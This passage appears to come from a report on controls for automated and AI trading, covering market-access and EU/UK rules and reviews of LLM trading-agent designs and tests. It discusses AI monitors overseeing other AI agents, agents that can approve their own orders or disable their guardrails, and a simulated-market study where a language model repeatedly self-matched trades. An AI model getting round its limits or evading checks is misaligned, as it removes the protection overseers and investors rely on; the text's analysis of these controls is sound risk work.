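The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost it. According to an SEC press release (2013), this was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its controls. It could not dismiss the consultant without written approval from SEC staff, and it had to adopt the consultant's recommendations unless the consultant accepted an alternative. For two years after the work ended, the consultant could not take any other job from Knight. Unlike Knight's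 own reviewers, the consultant was therefore protected from being overruled and from the temptation to be lenient in the hope of future business.

### Rule 15c3-5: the broker must hold the controls

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, also called the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lets customers direct their own trading under its identification.

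The rule requires two groups of controls. Financial controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate another order. Regulatory controls cover the remaining legal requirements. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), these controls include blocking orders in securities that the customer may not trade and immediately reporting each trade to surveillance staff.

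A limit that only triggers a warning is not enough. The SEC found that Knight violated the rule partly because its tools could not stop an order from going out. JPMorgan's limits had the same weakness.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", though in limited cases it may allocate some regulatory checks to another broker. A hedge fund that trades through a broker wants to trade quickly and in large amounts. If it could set its own limits, it could raise them whenever they restricted its trading.

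Brokers can lose this control without meaning to. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes some firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits unilaterally and others that relied on a vendor's tools without understanding how they worked. FINRA also looks at whether firms return temporarily raised limits to their earlier levels.

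The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC treated this as a violation in itself. The wording was an unnoticed drafting error. However, the reviews behind the certificate had likewise established that controls existed but not that they would work.

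Rule 15c3-5 separates the broker from its customers but does much less to separate people inside the broker. A firm that let traders set their own trading limits would still have "direct and exclusive control" over those limits, although the SEC could argue that such controls were not reasonably designed. The European rules address this gap directly.

### RTS 6: a kill switch and an independent monitor

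The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Article 1 requires a firm to separate its trading desks from supporting functions such as risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. The rule would have prohibited Leeson's role in Singapore.

Article 12 requires kill functionality, which means a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) called this essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

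A kill switch in this narrow sense would have done little for Knight, because the damage came from orders that had already executed, and SMARS kept sending more. Knight needed to shut down the program. Other parts of RTS 6 require a firm to be able to switch off an algorithm in stressed markets where necessary, without disrupting trading. The duty to identify the source of each order would also have helped, because Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes trying to find where the orders were coming from.

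Several of the automatic controls in RTS 6 would have acted sooner than any person. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must count each order towards these limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. Article 15 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle on Power Peg would have ended the incident early if Knight had set a sensible number.

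RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it, so a trader can't override a mistaken block alone. This exception is much narrower than JPMorgan's temporary increase in its bank-wide limit.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its trading in real time, and so must the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function. The risk control function may consist of the firm's own staff or a third party, and it counts as independent if it is "not hierarchically dependent on the trader" and can challenge the trader when necessary. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, five seconds of trading produced about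 7,400 trades and about $850,000 of the eventual loss, a small fraction of what the firm lost in the 45 minutes its staff took to respond.

Risk staff who can challenge traders may not be able to halt trading themselves. Article 16 requires the staff who monitor trading to start remedial action where necessary, but doesn't specify who holds the kill switch. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have direct access to it or to be in contact at all times with somebody who does. A firm could therefore apparently leave the switch with the trading desk. A risk officer would then have to persuade the traders to use it, possibly while they were still hoping to trade out of a loss.

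RTS 6 is stronger on evidence. Firms must compare their own trading logs with records from trading venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those records are available in real time. Barings' managers could have found Leeson's account this way. RTS 6 also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the algorithms and enough authority to challenge the people running them, which resembles the competence and influence that US bank regulators asked for in SR 11-7. RTS 6 does not address how firms pay these staff or whether the two monitors are likely to make the same mistakes.

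RTS 6 also requires someone designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading system before it is made. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it. The rules do not explicitly require these to be different people, although a firm would find it difficult to defend a record with the same name in both places.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. Article 16 in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the same two monitors as *Article 16 Real-time monitoring* in the EU's original version. The UK has since been moving related EU rules into its regulators' rulebooks, and the National Law Review reported that one of the FCA's 2025 instruments made technical changes on algorithmic trading.

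Firms still comply unevenly. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reported progress in governance, notably in firms' annual self-assessments. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* noted that most firms understood their obligations well, but that the review found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. Knight's 2012 failure also began with testing and deployment.

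### Article 14 of the EU AI Act: stopping a high-risk system

RTS 6 applies to trading algorithms of every kind. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the duty to be able to stop a system beyond finance to what it calls high-risk AI. This includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or identify people by their faces from a distance.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A safe state would be hard to define for a trading system, because stopping new orders leaves the firm holding whatever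 it has already bought. JPMorgan had this problem when Ina Drew ordered her traders to stop trading.

Developers must provide these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so they have some discretion over how to do so. Article 14 also requires the system to help its overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

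The Act goes further for one use, requiring something close to dual authorisation. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph.

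The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest, so this exception could remove the second check from some of the most serious cases.

The two people may also be less independent than the rule suggests. The recital that explains Article 14 allows one of them to be the person operating the system. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would record that two people had pressed a button, but not whether the second had looked at the photographs before seeing the first person's answer.

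These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

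Algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a bank's AI trading agent generally would not need an Article 14 stop procedure. It would have to meet RTS 6, which already applies. The same bank's AI system for deciding whom to lend to would need an Article 14 stop procedure from December 2027.

### What the UK's regulator expects of AI agents

The FCA has chosen not to write separate rules for AI. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised clients in June that regulated firms must manage AI through existing frameworks and should be able to show how their governance works in practice. Firms had struggled to tell how those frameworks applied to new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

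The regulator responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew them from its supervision of firms, discussions with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. The examples cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look more closely at AI and advises companies to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

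On 24 November the FCA followed this with a statement about AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the agent or bought it, so a bank can't defend a bad trade by blaming the model's supplier.

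Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls are needed to manage those risks in real time and under stress. Knight would have struggled with the last requirement, because PMON became unreliable when trading was heavy. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

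The FCA also considered customers' own agents. Albu reported that firms should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and whether to accept its payment instructions at all. In such a payment, the customer's agent is the maker and the bank is the checker. The bank did not design the agent and may know little about it, so it would need to confirm the customer's consent through a source other than the agent.

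Technology companies may fall under the same regime. The FCA warned that a business whose agents give financial advice or make payments needs authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also said it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

The statement requires the firm to have suitable controls but lets it choose them. This helps while the technology is changing quickly, because a detailed rule about today's agents could soon be out of date, but it also makes a weak control harder to spot in advance. The rule that applied to Knight was fairly specific, and the firm still persuaded itself that a monitoring screen was enough.

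### Whether the independent checker may be an AI

None of these rules expressly covers one AI agent checking another, but their wording allows it for some tasks and rules it out for others.

Checks on orders before they leave the firm are already automatic, and in practice have to be, because no person could have reviewed 1,500 orders a second. Nothing in Rule 15c3-5 or RTS 6 prohibits a firm from adding a language model to these checks, but a model would be an awkward replacement for fixed limits. The chief executive of a US broker must certify that the controls are reasonably designed, which is easier for a gate that always rejects orders above a certain size than for a model whose answer may change with the wording of a request. The requirement for "direct and exclusive control" could also be a problem if an outside company supplies the model and can update it without the broker's agreement,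 because that company could then change how the check behaves. This resembles the arrangement FINRA criticised, in which a trading venue could set a broker's limits.

RTS 6 is less clear about real-time monitoring. Article 16 allows either staff or a third party to do the independent monitoring, but it was evidently written with people in mind. Staff in charge of monitoring must respond to problems, and regulators must be able to reach them at all times. The monitoring systems exist "to assist staff". An AI agent could therefore watch the trades, raise alarms and perhaps halt the strategy agent, as long as a person remained in charge of the monitoring, but a firm probably could not hand over the whole function. The same applies to the trader in charge of the algorithm, so a firm that replaced its traders with a strategy agent would still need a person in that role.

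Article 14 of the AI Act is the clearest of the three. It assigns oversight to natural persons and requires two of them to confirm a biometric match. A second AI system could help them, but its agreement would not count as one of the two confirmations.

The initial halt needs to be automatic. Knight had people watching its positions from the moment the market opened, and they made matters worse when they intervened. Reviewers also tire when nearly everything they see is harmless. There is still a good argument for requiring human involvement, because a regulator can question a risk officer and hold a senior manager responsible for a decision. A person is also less likely than a second copy of the same model to share all of the strategy agent's mistakes. People work best in these arrangements when they set the limits, investigate alarms and decide whether to restart the system.

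If a firm uses an AI monitor under a human supervisor, the monitor can too easily pass RTS 6's test of independence. Two copies of one language model have no hierarchy between them, and the firm can instruct one to challenge the other. They would appear to meet Article 16's definition even if the same false news report led both to favour buying. RTS 6 also requires an annual stress test, in which firms run their systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This would show whether the AI monitor could keep up, but not how many of the strategy agent's bad trades it would miss.

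## Trading systems in which a risk-manager agent can reject a trade

RTS 6 does not rule out having one language model monitor another's trading, and researchers have been building such systems since 2024. Many of them give agents the roles found in a trading firm, including risk manager, but an agent with that title cannot always stop a trade. In TradingAgents, a well-known design, the risk agents only advise. The risk manager in AgenticAITA, a newer design, can reject a trade, but in a five-day trial all of its rejections came from fixed rules rather than its language model.

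### TradingAgents: a risk team that advises

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave the design its familiar form, a simulated trading firm staffed by language models. Four kinds of analyst study a company's accounts, the news, social media sentiment and past prices. Two researchers then debate the stock, one arguing for buying it and the other against, and a facilitator picks the winning side. A trader reads the results and proposes to buy, sell or hold. Three risk agents, one risk-seeking, one cautious and one neutral, discuss the proposal for a set number of rounds. A fund manager reads their discussion and makes the final decision.

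Only the fund manager can veto a trade. Xiao and colleagues expect the risk team to keep trading within predefined limits, but the team does this mainly by giving the trader feedback and suggesting adjustments. The fund manager decides which adjustments to make. According to the guide from Tauric Research, which maintains the software, the manager approves or rejects each proposal, and approved orders go to a simulated exchange.

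The manager can rewrite a trade as well as check it. If it raises an order from 100 shares to 500 and then approves the change, it has acted as both maker and checker. The developers renamed this agent in their code from risk manager to portfolio manager in March 2026, according to Tauric Research's *Changelog* (2026). The new name is more accurate, because the agent now issues its own rating on a five-step scale from Buy to Sell, while the trader chooses only between Buy, Hold and Sell. It also consults a log of its past decisions and the returns they earned. This feedback is useful for picking trades, but it gives a checker much the same goal as the trader.

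A later release, Tauric Research's *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, corrected a smaller fault. When the software could not read the manager's rating, it used to record a Hold, which is an ordinary trading decision and a risky one for someone who owns a falling share. It now flags the decision for review.

Xiao and colleagues published a log of one decision, on Apple shares in November 2024. The cautious risk agent pointed out that the shares were expensive relative to earnings and that company insiders had been selling, and it recommended waiting for a better price. The neutral agent suggested buying gradually and using stop-loss orders, which automatically close a position when the price reaches a set level. The manager accepted the cautious agent's concerns as valid but agreed to buy because it judged that Apple's strengths outweighed them. It also praised stop-loss orders but didn't set a price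 for one or say how many shares to buy. One log can't show how often the manager overrules the cautious agent, and Xiao and colleagues give no count of rejected trades.

The researchers tested the system on share prices from January to March 2024. Its simulated trades in Apple gained 26.6%, while holding the shares lost 5.2%. The researchers credit the risk agents' debates with keeping the largest fall from a peak to about 2% or less on each of three stocks. The test can't confirm this, because they did not run a version without the risk team. On each stock, at least one of the simple trading rules used for comparison had a smaller fall, although those rules earned far less.

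Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 academic trading designs and audited the code of the seven that had published it, including TradingAgents. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or position-size limit outside the language model. Four lack a component that their papers or documentation describe, which in QuantAgent's case is the risk agent. None contains code for executing orders, so a developer who wants to trade real money with one must write that code and could add hard limits there.

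Wang and Saxena also found that none of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. They estimate that even a system that trades daily should be able to react to a market shock within about 10 seconds, but TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to reach a decision.

*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, gives its risk component better evidence but no veto. A manager agent is the "sole decision-maker". The risk component tracks conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 1% of the system's daily results. If this figure drops suddenly, the component sends an alert and the manager is supposed to trade cautiously that day. The alert is based on actual profits and losses, so the manager can't change it by argument. However, the paper describes nothing that would block a trade if the manager ignored the alert, and JPMorgan's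 risk limits did not block trades either. The alert also arrives only after the system has lost money.

### AgenticAITA: four fixed rules, then a language model

*AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) describes a system whose risk manager can reject a trade outright. The system, AgenticAITA, trades perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. A program checks prices every minute and starts the agents only when a price has moved unusually far in either direction. The three agents then work in sequence.

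The Analyst is the strategy agent. It receives the last 20 minutes of prices, the current buy and sell orders on the exchange, and notes on its past trades in the same coin. It can bet that the price will rise (go long), bet that it will fall (go short), or wait. To trade, it must state an entry price, a stop-loss, a target price, a position size, its reasons, and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If it waits, the run ends.

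The Risk Manager first applies four hard gates. A proposal that passes all four goes to a language model, which decides whether to approve the trade and how large it should be.

The Executor then places the order, or only records it if the system is in test mode. It cannot override the Risk Manager's decision.

The gate on the stop-loss limits how far the price can move against the trade before the system closes it:

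stop distance = |entry price − stop-loss price| ÷ entry price

Suppose the Analyst wants to buy two coins, A and B, that both cost $100. The figures are invented.

| Hard gate | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal is long or short | Long: pass | Long: pass |
| Confidence is at least 0.60 | 0.80: pass | 0.70: pass |
| Stop distance is at most 2% | Stop at $97, or 3%: fail | Stop at $98.50, or 1.5%: pass |
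| Size is at most $500 | $400: pass | $400: pass |
| Result | Rejected | Goes to the language model |

The system rejects coin A without calling the Risk Manager's language model. Suppose the language model approves the purchase of coin B but reduces it to $300. If the price then fell to $98.50 and the system sold there, the loss would be $4.50.

The stop-loss gate is crude. It would reject a $100 purchase of coin A, even though that purchase would risk only $3, less than the approved purchase of coin B. It can also pass invalid proposals because the formula ignores whether the stop-loss is above or below the purchase price. For a purchase at $100, a stop-loss at $101 makes no sense because the price is already below it, but the proposal passes because the stop distance is only 1%.

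The order of the checks creates a larger gap. The $500 gate tests the size that the Analyst proposed, and the language model sets the final size afterward. Letteri does not describe a second test, and without one the model could turn a $400 proposal into an $800 order. Knight made a similar mistake when it checked customers' orders before they reached the program that malfunctioned. The average position in AgenticAITA's trial was $188, so the gap may never have mattered there. A developer could close it by applying the $500 gate again just before the Executor acts.

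None of the four gates limits the combined size of open positions. Ten $500 purchases of coins that rise and fall together would all pass, even though they amount to one $5,000 bet. The Analyst receives a score that favours coins moving independently of Bitcoin, but it can still buy a coin with a low score.

### A five-day trial without real orders

Letteri ran AgenticAITA without human intervention from 6 to 11 April 2026, using live prices from an exchange with more than 150 markets. The system recorded each trade it would have made instead of placing real orders, and calculated the profit or loss from later prices.

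The agents completed 157 runs. The Analyst chose to wait in 13 of them and sent a proposal to the Risk Manager in the other 144. The Risk Manager rejected 5 proposals, and the remaining 139 became simulated trades, which lost a total of $15.07.

That figure leaves out trading costs. Letteri estimated that realistic fees and price spreads, at 0.10% of each position, would have increased the loss to $41.16. Leaving out costs is common in this field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems that researchers had tested in simulations, on past data or in live markets, and only 47 of the studies reported explicit transaction costs.

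The loss is weak evidence of how the system would perform over a longer period. The system won 72 of its 139 trades, close to the result expected from coin flips, and Letteri does not claim that it can beat the market. Letteri wants at least 500 trades over 90 days of live trading before drawing conclusions about performance.

Letteri compares the loss with the $3,912 that an investor would have lost by holding $26,079 of Bitcoin futures while the price fell by 15%. This comparison is too favorable to AgenticAITA because the $26,079 is the total of all 139 positions over the five days, and the system may have had far less at risk at any one time. Letteri acknowledges that an investor who held cash would have lost nothing.

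Letteri also argues that the risk controls gave the system a buffer against wrong predictions. On average, the Analyst set its target price three times as far from the entry price as its stop-loss. If every trade had ended at one or the other, the system could have broken even by winning only a quarter of the time. But the average win was $1.11 and the average loss was $1.41, which gives a much higher threshold:

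win rate needed to break even = 1.41 ÷ (1.11 + 1.41) = 56%

The system lost money although it won 51.8% of its trades. The stop-loss gate had checked the Analyst's plan for each trade, but the trades as a whole did not turn out as planned.

### What the friction measure counts

A risk manager that approves everything adds nothing, so Letteri looked for evidence that the agents "exercise genuinely independent judgment". The measure for this is called agentic friction:

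friction = (hard-gate rejections + Analyst abstentions) ÷ runs = (5 + 13) ÷ 157 = 11.5%

In 13 of the 18 cases, the Analyst decided not to trade before any other agent had seen a proposal. A trading agent working alone could do the same, so these cases don't show that separating the roles stopped a trade. The counts therefore do not confirm, as Letteri claims, that the agents negotiate with each other.

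In the other five cases, the hard gates rejected the trade. These are real vetoes, but they come from four lines of arithmetic that would give the same results if the Risk Manager had no language model. Letteri does not report which gates the proposals failed or how the rejected trades would have turned out, so it is unclear whether the rejections saved money, though this would have been easy to calculate in a simulation.

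The language model reviewed the 139 proposals that had passed the gates and refused none of them, and all 139 became trades. The model could still be useful, because perhaps none of the proposals deserved refusal. Even a checker that refuses 2% of proposals would have about a 6% chance of approving 139 in a row. The model may also have helped by reducing the size of risky trades, but Letteri does not report how often it changed the size the Analyst proposed. Letteri acknowledges that abstentions and gate rejections are different and plans to report them separately.

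A better test would give the Risk Manager proposals that pass all four gates but contain a known fault, such as a purchase with its stop-loss above the entry price. The share of these proposals it approved would be its miss rate for that kind of fault. Including sound proposals would also show how often it wrongly blocks a trade.

The gates also depend on numbers that the Analyst supplies. This is not a serious problem for the size and stop-loss if the system executes them as stated, because an Analyst that writes $400 then gets a $400 trade. But nothing forces the Analyst's stated confidence to be accurate. An overconfident Analyst passes the 0.60 gate easily and may also get a larger position, because the Risk Manager is instructed to calculate the size from the Analyst's confidence. JPMorgan's traders had a similar advantage when their own analyst built the model that measured their risk.

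The trial gives some reason to doubt the confidence figures. Confidence averaged 0.757 for trades in the largest cryptocurrencies and 0.753 for trades in the least frequently traded coins, though 60% of the first group won and 49% of the second. The groups are small, with 15 and 69 trades, so the difference in win rates could be chance. But if confidence hardly varies between trades, a gate based on it can't separate good proposals from bad ones.

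The Analyst's most obvious fault was that it favored buying. It chose to go long in 142 of the 157 runs and short in only 2, during a week when Bitcoin fell 15%. The trigger can't explain this, because it responds equally to rises and falls. Letteri attributes the imbalance to a bias in the language model's financial reasoning and calls it the system's main limitation.

The Risk Manager did not correct this bias. At least 137 of the 139 approved trades were bets on rising prices, even though the goal in its instructions was "Proportional Portfolio Balancing". One possible reason is that all the agents ran on the same model, Alibaba's qwen3.5:9b, and may have shared the bias. Another is that each proposal looked reasonable by itself, and the problem was visible only across the whole series.

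Letteri proposes adding a Skeptic Agent whose only job would be to argue against the Analyst's proposals. TradingAgents already has agents with a similar job, and in the published Apple log the manager bought despite their objections. A fifth hard gate would be more dependable for this fault. It could add up the open positions from the system's trade records and reject any purchase that would make bets on rising prices exceed bets on falling prices by more than, say, $1,000. The Analyst could not get around that gate by reporting more confidence.

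## Tests of the limits placed on AI trading agents

Letteri counted how often AgenticAITA's hard gates rejected a trade but did not measure what the rejections saved or cost. Two studies from late 2026 provide some of that evidence. In a simulated market, a set of gates stopped an AI agent from trading with itself but also cut its ordinary trading by about 15%. A survey of 26 options-trading systems found that 22 can place orders, but only 4 of those calculate an order's maximum possible loss and enforce a limit on it.

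These limits now matter to ordinary investors. In September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood, a US broker, was offering its users agents that run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A simulated market for testing gates

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated exchange to measure detection, prevention and cost separately. Detection is how often an alarm goes off. Prevention is how much a gate reduces the gains of a trader who profits by moving the price, and cost is how much the gate hampers a legitimate trader.

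The exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. If the lowest offer to sell is $101, a trader who offers to buy at $101 trades immediately. A trader who offers only $98 has to wait and can cancel in the meantime. A market maker keeps offers to buy and sell in the book and earns the difference between the two prices when other traders accept both.

A market maker can trade with itself by accident, which is called a self-match. Suppose an agent has an old offer to sell at $101, the price rises, and the agent offers to buy at $102 without cancelling the old offer. If nobody else is selling for less, the exchange matches the two orders and the agent is both buyer and seller. Ownership doesn't change, but other traders see what looks like a real trade, so some people do this deliberately to fake activity.

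The researchers compared trading without a gate to trading under two kinds of gate. The per-order gate rejects a new order in any of these cases:

- The order is more than twice the reference depth, which is the quantity other traders typically have waiting at the best prices.
- It would leave the agent with orders waiting at a third price on the same side of the book.
- It would trade with one of the agent's own orders.
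- The agent has placed at least 20 orders in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them.

This gate checks the size of each order separately. It would reject one order for 60 lots (the market's unit of quantity) but could accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. To prevent this, the aggregate gate also caps the total quantity the agent has waiting on one side at twice the reference depth.

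Nandi and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 sessions and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In half the sessions the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and in the other half it acted as a market maker that could hold no more than 30 lots. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then sent new orders. Half the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku traded without a gate and under both gates, and Sonnet traded without a gate and under the aggregate gate.

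### What the gate stopped and what it cost

Neither model set off an alarm in the buying task. In market making, every alarm was for a self-match. The table gives Sonnet's results, and each row covers 30 sessions. Two-sided trading is the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold.

| Prompt and gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided trading |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, no gate | 10 | 22.9 lots |
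| Task only, aggregate gate | 0 | 18.1 lots |
| Reminder, no gate | 2 | 20.4 lots |
| Reminder, aggregate gate | 0 | 18.7 lots |

Across both prompts, the gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by an average of 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. The averages in the table suggest the reduction was about 21% without the reminder and about 8% with it.

Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule against a third price, only 16 would have been self-matches, and 9 exceeded the new cap on the total. Legitimate market makers often spread their offers over several prices, so the third-price rule restricted a fairly normal way of trading.

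These counts don't show how much each rule reduced trading, because the simulator records only the first rule that an order breaks, and some rejections matter more than others. In a test of a simple market-making program, the size cap rejected nearly three times as many orders as the cancellation rule. But in a similar test, switching off the cancellation rule alone restored nearly all the lost trading. To find how much the rule against self-matches reduces trading, the researchers would need to run Sonnet with only that rule switched on. If it reduced trading only slightly, a firm could drop the other rules for agents like this one.

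Without a gate, the reminder reduced the number of Sonnet sessions with a self-match from 10 to 2 and had no detectable effect on the amount of trading. For Haiku, which self-matched in only 3 of 240 sessions without a gate, the reminder cut trading by about a fifth and had no detectable benefit. A firm that switches models therefore can't assume that an instruction will work as it did before, whereas a rule against self-matches works the same way for any model.

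The experiment covered one simulated security, two models from one company and one wording of the reminder. The researchers' comparisons also excluded the 7 to 8% of sessions in which a model sent a reply the software could not read.

### Why zero alarms can prove very little

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's alarms to zero, but this result was certain before trading began. The alarm goes off after a self-match, and the gate rejects every order that would cause one, so there would have been no alarms however often Sonnet attempted a self-match. The 16 rejected attempts in the gate's log are more informative, because they show that Sonnet was still making the mistake and might well repeat it on an exchange without such a gate.

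The cap on total quantity makes another alarm equally uninformative. This alarm looks for a group of waiting orders that add up to at least three times the reference depth, but the gate stops them at twice:

largest total the gate allows = 2 × depth < 3 × depth = smallest total that sets off the alarm

If the gate blocks every order that would trigger an alarm, the alarm stays silent whether or not it works. A supervisor who saw only the number of alarms might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to follow the rules or that the surveillance worked. Nandi and colleagues recommend recording each attempted order, the gate's reason for accepting or rejecting it, the resulting trades and any alarms. Surveillance rules can also miss patterns they weren't written to catch, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence even without a gate.

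### Why an option can lose more than the trader paid

The gates in TradeGauntlet limit the size of orders, but the size of an options order is a poor guide to how much the trader can lose. A call option gives its holder the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A put option gives the right to sell them. The buyer pays a premium and can let the option lapse, so the premium is the most the buyer can lose. The seller keeps the premium but must trade if the buyer chooses to. A call seller who doesn't own the shares may have to buy them at the market price, however high, so the possible loss has no limit.

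Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example with puts. An agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95 as protection. After paying for the second put, it keeps $1 per share. If the shares become worthless, the agent has to buy 100 of them at $100 but can sell them at $95. Its largest possible loss is:

with the protective put: (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400

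without it: (100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

The second figure assumes that the agent still keeps only $1 per share, but it would keep a little more because it would not have paid for protection.

In both cases the agent has sold one put and is betting that the share price will not fall far. Both positions would count the same toward a limit on the number of options sold, even though one can lose about 25 times as much as the other. Human traders have made this kind of bet too. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund that had sold unprotected options on it told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

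### What 26 options-trading systems enforce

Wang and Saxena scored eight interfaces that brokers provide for customers' AI agents, 16 open-source projects and two academic designs. They read the documentation and code but did not run the systems, so a safeguard could be missing or switched off in practice. They chose nine of the projects to illustrate particular designs, so the totals are not estimates for the whole field. No second person repeated the scoring.

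The table covers the 22 systems that can place orders. The last three rows divide them by whether anything outside the language model limits an order before it goes out.

| Safeguard | What the score means | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | The system calculates the most an order can lose and enforces a limit before placing it | 4 |
| Outside limit: full score | A cap or a compulsory human approval applies to every order, and the agent cannot clear it | 10 |
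| Outside limit: partial score | The control is optional, the agent can clear it, or only the broker's eligibility rules apply | 7 |
| Outside limit: no score | The public material describes no such control | 5 |

The four systems that enforce a maximum loss are the interfaces of two brokers, Robinhood and Alpaca, and two little-used open-source projects. Alpaca's interface doesn't check whether a sold option has protection, but the brokerage rejects any customer's order to sell an unprotected option.

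Three of the ten systems with full scores require a person to approve every order, yet all three can still reach an unlimited loss. A customer could easily approve an order without its protective half, because it looks routine and brings in money.

The broker tastytrade also receives a full score, which seems generous. Its interface requires the agent to submit a trial order, then return the code it receives within 60 seconds to place the real order. The same agent submits both orders, so it acts as maker and checker. The code shows only that the order did not change between the two steps. In their notes, Wang and Saxena describe this as the only gate on the order and acknowledge that the agent can pass it.

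The paper summarises the seven partial scores as cases in which "the agent can clear or disable" the limit. This is true of some, but the paper's criterion for a partial score is broader. OpenProphet, an open-source trading agent, fits the description because it can overwrite all its guardrails with a single command. In another project, schwab-mcp, the person who starts the software can switch off human approval, but the notes contain no evidence that the agent can. The agent itself can therefore probably remove the limit in fewer than seven of the systems.

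One of the five systems without a score comes from the broker Webull. Its code contains limits on the value and quantity of an order, but the part that checks options orders never uses them. Knight Capital's $2 million position limit had the same flaw.

Thirteen of the 26 systems can reach an unlimited loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces. None of the 26 authenticates the news and other text its agent reads, and none checks market data against an independent source. If false information misleads the agent, a limit on the order may be the only protection left. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money, so these scores describe what could happen.

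### In the prompt, in the agent's software or at the broker

A developer can write a limit into the model's prompt or into the code around the model, and a broker can enforce one when the order arrives. The three places differ in who can get around the limit and in what it can take into account:

| Place | Who could get around the limit | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model, by ignoring or misreading it | Anything the developer can put into words |
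| Agent's software | The developer or customer, and the agent if it can edit the settings | The strategy's plans, and its positions at several brokers |
| Broker | The broker, and the customer if the broker allows it | Every order and position in the account, whichever agent placed it |

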